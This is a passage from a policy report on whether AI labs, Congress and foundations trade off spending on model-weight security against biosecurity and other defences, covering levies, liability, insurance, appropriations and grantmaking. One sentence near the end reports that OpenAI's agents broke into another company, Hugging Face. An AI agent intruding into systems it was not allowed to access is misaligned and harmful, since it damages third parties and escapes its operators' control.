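| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 3% of revenue from the use of models | Redistribution of some kind |

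None of these plans reserves money for biosecurity. Kelly's bill comes closest, since its stated aims include mitigating harms from wider use of AI, but the programmes it lists are for workers. In June 2026, Amodei also called for taxes on AI companies to fund a universal basic income (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). In July, President Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details (Chow, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, 2026).

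Even a small percentage could raise a lot of money. At 3% of revenue, Anthropic would owe $510 million for the third quarter, or about $2 billion over a year. In the hypothetical example, one company's payments would cover the labs' whole share of the defence programme.

Many of the objections to these taxes concern jobs. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center says in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* that nobody yet knows how disruptive AI will be. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group, says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that AI has so far made employees more productive rather than replacing them. These are reasonable doubts about a tax meant to help displaced workers, but they hardly apply to a biosecurity levy, which could be worth having even if nobody lost a job.

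The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* raises a more general objection. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, and one that raises serious money probably won't slow AI down much. A government that wants to pay for vaccines should therefore choose a broad tax at a low rate, such as the 3% tax on revenue. To discourage dangerous models, it would need a tax that falls mainly on those models, and success would mean collecting very little.

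### Liability and compulsory insurance

A state can make developers pay for the damage after a disaster instead of collecting money every year. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The rule would apply to catastrophes that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy property worth $1 billion. It would cover only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

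Under the bill, a developer that publishes its weights would remain liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by a version that someone else modified. The bill would also make each developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that its model causes. Read literally, this provision would cover such harm from a stolen copy.

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. The incentive that liability gives it to reduce the risk is therefore only a tenth of the expected harm.

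Compulsory insurance can raise that share. If the law required $500 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year, and a lab that halved the danger could ask to pay half as much. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends requiring cover only for catastrophes and encouraging the leading labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout would forbid a lab to insure itself through a subsidiary that serves nobody else. Insured companies may become careless, but Trout argues that a good insurer inspects its customers and charges risky ones more. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

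Insurance depends on liability, since a lab that nobody can sue has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they impose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers how to fund the largest claims. Catastrophe bonds would let investors take on some of the risk, but investors know far less about the models than the labs do. Alternatively, the law could make the rest of the industry share whatever a bankrupt lab still owed.

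A mutual might pay for some public goods because they would reduce its claims. In the sewage example, suppose a quarter of the first station's value to households comes from preventing harm that the labs would have to compensate. That shifts $12.5 million of the benefit from households to the labs, raising the labs' joint benefit from $5 million to $17.5 million. No lab would pay $10 million for the station alone, because its share of the benefit is only $3.5 million, but a mutual of all five labs would. The mutual would not build a second station, which would be worth only $8.75 million to its members, even though the country needs five stations.

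Weil, who thinks liability should be central to AI policy, agrees that it can't solve public-good problems by itself. Liability also works poorly for disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become such disasters, but some disasters may happen without a smaller accident first. Liability for a biological attack may also be hard to prove, because victims may never learn which AI model, if any, the attacker used.

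### Conditions of release and voluntary gifts

A regulator could require a lab to pay into a defence fund before releasing a model. It could base the payment on how much the model helped people with dangerous biology in tests, which would be closer to Pigou's tax than a flat percentage of revenue would be. The lab would pay before any harm occurred, and even the developer of an open model would have to pay once.

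But the Commission notes that the United States has no federal rule requiring developers to test for biological risk before release. The regulator would therefore first need the tests and the power to block a model. The condition would also not cover a model stolen before release. Labs might keep their most dangerous models for internal use to avoid paying, which could reduce the risk to the public from customers without reducing the risk from thieves.

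Labs can give voluntarily without any new law. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces that the company will sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, for developers of biodefence tools. One of the first recipients, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software to screen DNA orders. Such gifts may be useful, and they cost the lab less than cash would. But the lab decides how much to give and when to stop, and it naturally gives what it makes, which doesn't include physical supplies such as stockpiled respirators.

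### Which payments would compete with weight security

How legislators write the payment rule largely determines whether societal defence competes with weight security within a lab's budget. If a lab owes 3% of its revenue, cancelling a security contract doesn't change what it owes or send more money to biosecurity. The same is true of a fixed fee for releasing a model. General taxation doesn't involve the lab's safety budget.

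A levy could still reduce weight security by leaving the lab with less money. The hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year, including $200 million on security and $300 million on other safety work. Suppose it must pay a $100 million levy. If its executives treat the levy as an ordinary tax and cut all spending proportionally, security loses $2 million. If they take the levy from a shared safety budget and cut both parts proportionally, security loses $40 million. Legislators can make the smaller loss more likely by presenting the levy as a sales tax rather than as a contribution to safety.

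Security spending would compete directly with biosecurity funding if a lab could deduct it from the levy. A lab that owed $300 million and spent $200 million on security would pay only $100 million into the biosecurity fund. Up to the limit of the levy, each dollar added to security would come out of the fund and each dollar cut from security would go into it, a pass-through rate of 1. The deduction would probably be popular because it appears to reward responsible companies. Letting a lab choose between reaching SL4 and paying for societal defence would have a similar effect.

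A subsidy avoids this problem if the government doesn't cap it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a tax incentive that covers both security and research into responsible AI. A company that spent more on one would not lose its incentive for the other. If Congress capped the amount each company could claim, claiming more for one could leave less for the other.

Liability gives a lab reasons to spend on both weight security and societal defences, but progress on one reduces the value of the other. In the earlier calculation, a lab that would lose $10 billion from a theft spent $347 million on security. If liability for a thief's misuse adds $20 billion to that loss, the best amount rises to about $675 million. If the government then builds defences that halve the damage a thief could do, the lab's total loss falls to $20 billion. Its best spending on security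 falls by about $142 million, to $532 million, even though no money moved between the two. That is a sensible response to a smaller danger, provided the lab is liable for all the harm. A lab that could go bankrupt before paying for all of it might already have been spending too little.

Voluntary gifts are the most likely to compete with other safety spending, because the same executives decide on both and may feel they have done enough for safety once they have announced one. A biosecurity gift that comes out of a shared safety budget leaves less for weight security or alignment research. If it comes out of the marketing budget, as it might when it also promotes a product, it takes nothing from the security team.

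## Do governments have to choose between securing weights and other defences?

In the United States, Congress divides money among separate spending bills before any official can weigh a secure data centre against a vaccine. This makes it harder for the government to move money between weight security and societal defence, even though the taxes that pay for both go into one treasury.

### Separate bills and ceilings

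Congress funds most federal agencies through twelve annual appropriations bills, and a different subcommittee writes each one. The House and Senate appropriations committees each divide an overall total among their subcommittees. A subcommittee's share, called its allocation, limits how much funding its bill can provide.

Funding for weight security and societal defence comes from at least five of these bills. The health bill, which also covers labour and education, pays for vaccines, medical stockpiles and disease surveillance. The commerce, justice and science bill pays for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team that tests commercial AI models. The homeland security bill funds CISA, the defence bill funds DARPA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, and the energy and water bill funds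 the Department of Energy.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* sets $209.9 billion for the health bill in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets $81.1 billion for that bill. The committee describes each figure as consistent with the bill's own allocation. Defence gets nearly $1.1 trillion, including intelligence, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

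Congress has not yet settled the 2027 amounts. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap law expires on 11 December. Stopgaps normally continue last year's programmes and don't allow new ones.

### What governments spend now

The main American agency for biodefence is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department. One of its offices, BARDA, pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs against threats such as anthrax. ASPR makes the first purchases of these products through Project BioShield and keeps supplies ready in its stockpile.

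| Programme | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR, total | $3.7 billion | $3.3 billion | −10% |
| BARDA (part of ASPR) | $1,050 million | $654 million | −38% |
| Project BioShield (part of ASPR) | $850 million | $725 million | −15% |
| National stockpile (part of ASPR) | $1,000 million | $938 million | −6% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), core programmes | $9.2 billion | $5.5 billion | −41% |
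| NIST, without projects that legislators earmarked | $1,184 million | $854 million | −28% |
| CAISI (part of NIST) | $11 million | $28 million | +155% |

The ASPR figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, the CDC figures from the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the last two rows from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). Some of the cuts are smaller than they look. About $105 million of BARDA's cut would move to another budget line to pay the same office's salaries, and the administration wants to move several CDC programmes elsewhere.

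Under the request, AI testing would therefore grow quickly while biodefence shrinks. But CAISI's growth can explain little of the biodefence cut, because its proposed increase of $17 million is only about 5% of the $355 million that ASPR would lose. ASPR also wants to spend more on making the ingredients of common medicines in the United States, so some of the competition for biodefence money comes from within the agency.

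The House has treated biodefence more favourably. The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) announces $105 million more for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The committee Democrats' summary of the bill, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, reports a $44 million cut to ASPR as a whole. Both can be right if other ASPR programmes lose more than countermeasures gain. Since the House also cut the whole health bill by $5.6 billion, any increase had to come from other programmes in the bill, such as education.

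Even the 2026 budget falls far short of what the agencies want. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (July 2026) estimated the need at $66.9 billion over the five years from 2025 to 2029, $33.5 billion more than flat funding would provide. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of that gap. The agencies that would receive the money made these estimates without considering competing priorities.

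Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million from the government, roughly ten times what CAISI gets in a year. When ministers made the taskforce a permanent institute, they promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. The institute belongs to the science and technology department, while the health department pays for pandemic preparations, so the two draw on separate departmental budgets in Britain too.

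### Following a saved dollar

Suppose CAISI runs a $1 million project to help labs protect their weights, and officials cancel it. During the current year, NIST can't simply send the money to ASPR. Congress limits how far agencies can move money between programmes. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee expects health agencies to justify any reallocation in detail. NIST would probably spend the money on another project of its own.

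If NIST asked for $1 million less the next year, its subcommittee would still have the same spending ceiling and could give the money to NASA or the FBI. To move the money to health, the leaders of the full committee would have to lower that ceiling and raise the one for health. The health subcommittee would then have to choose ASPR over cancer research and schools.

If there is a 10% chance that the leaders move the money to the health bill, and ASPR then gets its usual share of about 1.8%, an average of less than a fifth of a cent of each saved dollar reaches ASPR. Biodefence would have to prevent more than 500 times as much harm per dollar as the cancelled project to justify the cut. At the same 10% chance, if Congress moved the money specifically for biodefence and ASPR received half of it, the average would still be only 5 cents.

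The president's 2027 budget request is a real example on a larger scale. James (2026), in *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, reports that the request would cut $12.3 billion from the Commerce Department, the science agencies and some smaller bodies. The Justice Department would gain $4.8 billion, and the bill's total would fall by the other $7.5 billion. ASPR would get none of that money, because the request cuts its budget too.

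This administration wanted to cut most civilian programmes, and another administration might spend the savings on vaccines. But a Congress that wanted more biodefence could take the money from almost anywhere in the federal budget, and would have no particular reason to start with a programme as small as CAISI.

### Where public money does compete

Competition is much more direct inside an agency. CISA helps water utilities and other essential services defend themselves, and Sella Nevo's plan for SL5 would also have the agency work on lab security. CISA can't quickly hire more specialists, so each one it assigns to a lab is one fewer for the utilities. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 budget appendix proposes to cut about $360 million from CISA, which would make it harder to choose between labs and utilities.

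Biodefence programmes compete with one another in much the same way. When BARDA finishes developing a drug, the stockpile may have to buy it, store it and replace it when it expires. ASPR expects up to thirteen products to move into the stockpile by 2029 and admits that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace. Without stockpile purchases, companies may stop making products that have no other buyer. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations says that competing interests among the health agencies keep the government from setting clear priorities.

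The bills also share an overall spending total. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the non-defence programmes that Congress funds each year received a combined $783 billion in 2026. If Congress added a weight-security project costing $6 billion a year without raising that total, and cut every other programme in proportion, ASPR would lose about $28 million a year, less than a tenth of the cut the president has requested.

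This total isn't completely fixed either. Congress can exceed the normal limits by designating spending as emergency spending, and it often does so once an outbreak has begun. Vaccines can therefore be easier to fund during a pandemic than before one, whatever the government spends on AI security.

### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint to develop the tools for SL5, so that this level is available as an option even if nobody uses all the tools straight away. Nevo argues that the sprint wouldn't by itself slow AI development, and that each part would be useful even without the others.

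| What the government would do | Agencies | Bill that funds them |
|---|---|---|
| Help labs search their software for weaknesses | NSA and CISA | Defence; homeland security |
| Rewrite insecure software and prove that programs work as intended | DARPA | Defence |
| Develop chips that resist tampering | National Science Foundation and DARPA | Commerce, justice and science; defence |
| Develop background checks for lab staff | CISA, with a defence security agency | Homeland security; defence |
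| Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible | CAISI and the defence and energy departments | Commerce, justice and science; defence; energy and water |
| Build pilot sites, then full-scale data centres | Defence or energy department | Defence or energy and water |
| Attack important AI systems every quarter to test them | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Defence |

None of these agencies depends on the health bill for funding, so most of the work would compete for money with weapons, intelligence or other science before it competed with vaccines.

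The pilot sites would run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection. The test attacks would use methods that private testers can't copy, including previously unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

Nevo estimates a cost only for the full-scale data centres, at "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as the energy department does with its national laboratories. The government and companies would also build them together, though Nevo doesn't say how they would split the cost.

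If the data centres cost $30 billion over five years, the annual cost would be $6 billion, which is about half a percent of the Senate's defence bill but more than 7% of its commerce, justice and science bill. The choice of agency would therefore largely determine which programmes had to compete with the data centres for money. The government might recover some of the cost by renting computing power to labs. The richest labs could also pay for much of the construction themselves, since $30 billion is only about 3% of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases.

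### Whether a subsidy adds to what labs spend

A lab that receives public money for security may use it to replace its own spending, which economists call crowding out. In the earlier example, a lab spent $347 million on security for commercial reasons, while $1,314 million would have been best for society. If the government gives that lab $266 million for security, the lab can cut its own contribution to $81 million and spend the savings on more chips, leaving its weights no safer than before.

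A subsidy works better if it lowers the price of each additional measure. The table uses the same function as the example, in which spending $100 million on security halves the chance of theft.

| Policy | Total spent on security | Lab pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $347 million | $347 million | $0 |
| Fixed grant | $347 million | $81 million | $266 million |
| Government pays half of the security bill | $532 million | $266 million | $266 million |
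| Government pays 90% of the security bill | $1,314 million | $131 million | $1,183 million |
| Law requires the amount that is best for society | $1,314 million | $1,314 million | Inspections |

The option in the third row costs the government the same as the fixed grant but buys $185 million more security. The government can also avoid crowding out a lab's own spending by paying for things the lab would never buy, such as an SL5 data centre.

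In theory, a town should treat an unconditional federal grant like an equal rise in its residents' incomes, because both make residents better off by the same amount. Real recipients don't always do so. James Hines and Richard Thaler reviewed the evidence in *The Flypaper Effect* (1995), named for the idea that money sticks where it hits. When residents earn another dollar, local public spending rises by only about 5 to 10 cents. In the studies they reviewed, another dollar of grant money raised it by about 25 cents to a full dollar.

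Later work suggests that grants don't always increase total spending on what they are meant to fund. Brian Knight pointed out in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-Out of State Government Spending* (2002) that states which want more roads also tend to win more federal money for them, so the grants can appear to cause spending that the states had planned anyway. To correct for this, he compared states whose members of Congress had more or less power over highway money, and found that grants displaced the states' own road spending almost dollar for dollar. Nora Gordon's *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004) found that grants for poor pupils at first raised school spending by the full amount of the grant, but within about three years local governments had cut their own contributions by roughly as much.

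These findings apply most directly to public health. The president's request would end $240 million a year in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. If each grant dollar had raised total spending on this work by between 25 cents and a dollar, and cuts have the same effect in reverse, total spending would fall by $60 million to $240 million. Gordon's result suggests that local funders might make up more of the loss over time.

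The research is a weaker guide to how labs would behave, because a company with a clear use for more chips may redirect its own money faster than a town council would. Knight's warning still applies, since the labs most eager for security grants may be those that had already planned the work. The studies also don't show what Congress would do with money it saved, because they cover governments that receive grants, and Congress sets its own budget.

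### Making the labs pay

The rule in the last row of the table achieves the same security as the 90% subsidy with almost no public money. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that created these systems believed that market forces alone wouldn't produce enough protection. The systems worked less well when leadership and resources, requirements, compliance checks or penalties were weak.

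Mitch and colleagues describe several ways to apply this to AI:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect them, and it could punish violations or suspend their operations.
- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet certain standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.
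- The government could share intelligence and expertise with labs without imposing any standards.

They expect legal requirements to provide the most security, including against state attackers, and to cost companies the most. Purchasing rules would affect only labs that want government business, and strict rules might drive some of those labs away. Taxpayers would also pay more if labs raised their prices to cover the cost of complying.

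Even legal requirements need some public money. If the new institute employed 200 people at $300,000 each, it would cost $60 million a year, more than twice the proposed budget for CAISI. Labs could cover this through licence fees, as American nuclear plants do for most of their regulator's budget. Labs can also deduct security spending once they make taxable profits, so at the 21% federal tax rate, an extra $967 million of security spending would eventually reduce federal revenue by about $203 million.

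The inspectors would also need enough skill to test a lab's defences against state attackers. The government employs few such people, and many of them work for the NSA or CISA. A regulation can therefore take skilled staff away from other defences even when it hardly affects anyone's budget.

### The cost in political attention

Legislators have limited time and favours to use in persuading colleagues, and even an inexpensive, popular rule can take a lot of both. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the federal programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants. But one senator, Rand Paul, objected to a quick vote, the Senate left for its summer break, and the programme expired. A strict rule for AI labs would probably have richer and more determined opponents.

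Bills on weight security and biosecurity don't compete at every stage. AI standards usually go through the House Science Committee, while the Energy and Commerce Committee handles most biodefence law. In June 2026, a House Science panel advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). House Science doesn't write vaccine bills, so working on this one didn't take its members' time away from them. The bill only authorises the money, so appropriators would still have to provide it.

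Weight security and other defences are more likely to compete on the Senate floor, where time is short and most bills need 60 votes. The same few senators may care about both AI rules and mandatory screening of DNA orders. If they use up their influence on weight security, they may have to accept a weaker screening bill. Leaders can reduce the conflict by adding both measures to a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence policy act.

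Political attention can also grow, and a serious theft or a biological attack that involved AI would probably make both kinds of law easier to pass. There is no good estimate of how often work on one bill delays another, so competition for attention is a weaker reason to drop a security rule than a known loss of money would be. It matters most for people who lobby Congress, who must decide what to ask for first.

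### Whom the labs expect to pay

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations called for cyber defences to be strengthened quickly. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists cloud providers, security companies, telecoms and financial firms, and think tanks among the signatories. The signatories warn in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months, and that hospitals and water plants are at risk.

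The signatories expect every organisation to fix its own most dangerous weaknesses. They ask governments to "fund cyber defense", beginning with essential services that lack staff or money, and ask leading AI companies for "significant funding", access to models and practical help. This resembles charging organisations that can pay and using taxes to cover the rest. But the letter contains no amounts or deadlines, so a lab could give very little and still say it had kept its word.

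Several signatories sell security tools or AI models and would gain customers if governments paid hospitals to buy them. This commercial interest strengthens the case for asking the labs to name a sum before the government does, though it doesn't make the request wrong, since a rural hospital may need the help regardless of who profits.

The letter makes no specific request about model weights, so the public money it asks for would go to societal defence. CISA is responsible for much of that work, and the first obstacle would be the proposed $360 million cut to its budget. Labs could lobby against the cut without spending less on their own security, and doing so would help the hospitals and water plants mentioned in their letter.

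## Do philanthropic funders have to choose?

Of the three kinds of funder, foundations come closest to facing the choice that advocates of a shift have in mind. A foundation that funds both weight security and biosecurity can cancel a grant for one and approve a grant for the other at the same board meeting, while Congress would have to change at least two spending bills. The foundation also plans its total spending for the year, and it has no shareholders who would rather take the savings as profit.

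### One board and one total

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, helps wealthy donors decide where to give. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025 to causes including malaria, farm animals, biosecurity and AI, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

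Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in the letter that the organisation has usually tried to divide this money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. A funder that applied this rule strictly would treat weight security and biosecurity as direct competitors. If its last dollar for security research prevented $3 of harm and its last dollar for vaccines prevented $5, it would move money to vaccines until the two were equal. Berger writes that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between funds.

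The pass-through rate then depends on who reassigns the money. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists alignment research and information security among the fields that a single call for proposals would support. If the staff running that call turned down a security project, almost all the money could go to other AI safety work. If the money instead went back to the whole organisation to be divided as it was in 2025, less than 16 cents of each dollar would reach technical AI safety. Much of the rest would go to causes such as malaria. Even 16 cents is about five times what the hypothetical lab would pass on if it divided its savings in proportion.

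Smaller funders make the same kind of choice. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals in biosecurity and cybersecurity at the same time. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees who shared a little over $5 million. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, asked for tools to secure advanced AI systems, then warned applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the next round.

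### What limits the choice

Many donors decide in advance what their money is for. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. According to one of its calls for AI proposals, reproduced on the listing site Granted AI, more than 20 other philanthropists might fund good applications, though each gives far less to the problem than Coefficient Giving does and most have narrow interests. Donors have also put just over $140 million into a Coefficient Giving fund for Strep A vaccines, and the organisation can't spend that money on AI.

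Foundations also need people to find and vet projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few advisers can do this work for them. The post is a recruitment notice, so its writer has good reason to stress the shortage. But Berger also warns that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes so much of his staff's time.

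When staff time is scarcer than money, a small grant can displace a much larger one. Suppose a grantmaker has time to investigate 20 proposals a year, and a $200,000 security project takes as long to investigate as a $2 million alignment project. If the foundation has money left over at the end of the year, choosing the security project over the alignment project has reduced alignment funding by $2 million.

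A planned total can also grow. Coefficient Giving's total grew by more than half in 2025, and its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. Nearly all its funds have larger budgets for 2026. In December 2025 the organisation promised $175 million for 2026 to projects recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It later raised this to $1 billion because it expected much more philanthropic money. A foundation growing this fast can add a security grant without cutting anything, although the grant may slow the growth of another programme.

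Money that a foundation doesn't spend this year normally stays available for charity, unlike money a lab saves. If a foundation cancels a security grant, the money may therefore go to biosecurity a few years later. The delay matters if the danger arrives before the money does.

### What donors buy in security

Donors mostly pay for research, standards, training and advocacy, which cost far less than the guards, hardware and engineers that labs pay for. Coefficient Giving's entire 2025 budget for technical AI safety was less than half of the $347 million that one lab spent on security in the commercial example.

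Gifts paid for RAND's study of model weights, but the public record doesn't list its cost separately. Politico reported in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Some of that may have supported research on weights.

The funding of the SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard for that level, is even less clear. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, doesn't name a funder on the project's page. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $240,597 for the Institute, but for work on export controls for AI chips. The project's page lists a team of six, including the Institute's chief executive. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $1.8 million a year, or just over 1% of Coefficient Giving's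 2025 grants for technical AI safety.

Other grant records give an idea of the usual sums. Two of the security grants below appear in Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp* and its page on the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which copy the funder's descriptions. The record of the Rutgers grant comes from Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports the grant to Redwood Research.

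| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | Research on attacks against machine learning | $150,000 |
| Conjecture | Four-week AI security course for 20 people | $223,134 |
| Rutgers University | International discussions on governing the life sciences | $400,000 |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research | $36 million |
| Various recipients in 2025 (more than 200 grants) | Technical AI safety | $157 million |

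These grants are only examples from different years, so they don't show how much donors spend on security in total. But the two security grants together are about 1% of the size of the one to Redwood Research. If most security grants are this small, ending them would free very little money for alignment or biosecurity. Donors would face a much harder choice if they started buying data centres.

### The OpenAI Foundation's first year

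The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has far more wealth than it currently spends. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). In the spring of 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, a minimum that is less than 1% of the stake (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The money will go to life sciences, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience".

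The resilience programme includes much of what this report means by other safety spending. For biosecurity, Taylor promises better detection, prevention and mitigation of outbreaks, whether natural or caused with the help of AI. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. For model safety, the Foundation plans to fund independent testing, industry standards and basic research. The programme also covers cyber-defence and AI's effects on young people.

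Zaremba notes that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cybersecurity and expects to put significant resources into organisations that can't. By that reasoning, securing a lab's weights would be a low priority for funding.

The Foundation had announced these sums by the beginning of December 2026:

| Programme | When announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First life sciences grants | April | $100 million |
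| AI resilience | Around the start of June, not yet final | More than $130 million |
| Public health datasets | September | More than $125 million |
| Community nonprofits | Spring and October | $59.5 million |

The figure for datasets comes from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). The figure for community grants combines $9.5 million reported in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* with $50 million for 163 groups reported in its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Without the jobs programme, the table adds up to about $415 million, and AI resilience is a little under a third of that.

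One resilience grant gives $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says the money should cut the wait between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and extend the swab programme to three more cities. SecureBio adds that a system to protect a whole country would need much more money.

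Model safety seems to be further behind. In August 2026 the Foundation was still looking for the programme's first grantmaker, who would make recommendations to the board, according to the job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September. The Foundation had well over $100 billion in shares, but it had not yet hired anyone to run these grants and was short of staff and worthwhile projects. Spending less on biosecurity would therefore probably not have sped up its alignment grants.

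OpenAI itself provides funding and other support that doesn't come out of the Foundation's budget. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for outside alignment research, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes another $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and support for essential services.

### When the money comes from a lab

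The OpenAI Foundation can influence weight security without making a grant, because it appoints OpenAI's board. If the board made the company spend another $100 million on security and the company's value fell by the same amount, the Foundation's stake would lose $26 million and the other shareholders would lose $74 million. If the Foundation gave OpenAI a grant for the same purpose, it would pay the whole $100 million at first and get back at most $26 million through its shares. If the Foundation wants better security at OpenAI, it should therefore use its votes before its grant budget.

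It also has a financial reason to want that security. If a theft reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion, which is 13 times what it plans to give away in a year.

Cutting OpenAI's security budget would add very little to the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity grants. If OpenAI saved $100 million and its value rose by the same amount, the Foundation would be $26 million richer. At its present rate of giving, it would spend about $200,000 of that each year across all its programmes.

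Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund it owns, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, so 5% would be worth about $75 billion.

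The fund probably won't pay for alignment research at Anthropic. The company says its safety research has commercial as well as public value and therefore belongs inside the business. Its main example of what the fund might do is help with the effects of AI on jobs. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying, so the fund can't use them to campaign for stricter security laws.

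Anthropic's founders and staff have more freedom. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Olson reports that about half the employees take part in donation matching. The company matched some early employees' donations three to one. Some of these donors may care a great deal about biosecurity, but they don't decide together how to divide a single budget. An employee who decides against a security charity might give to a hospital or keep the shares.

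Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI would then depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research, for instance, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. If AI shares collapsed, donors would have less money for safety work outside the labs just when labs were cutting their own safety budgets. Alignment research could then lose money from both sources without weight security gaining any.

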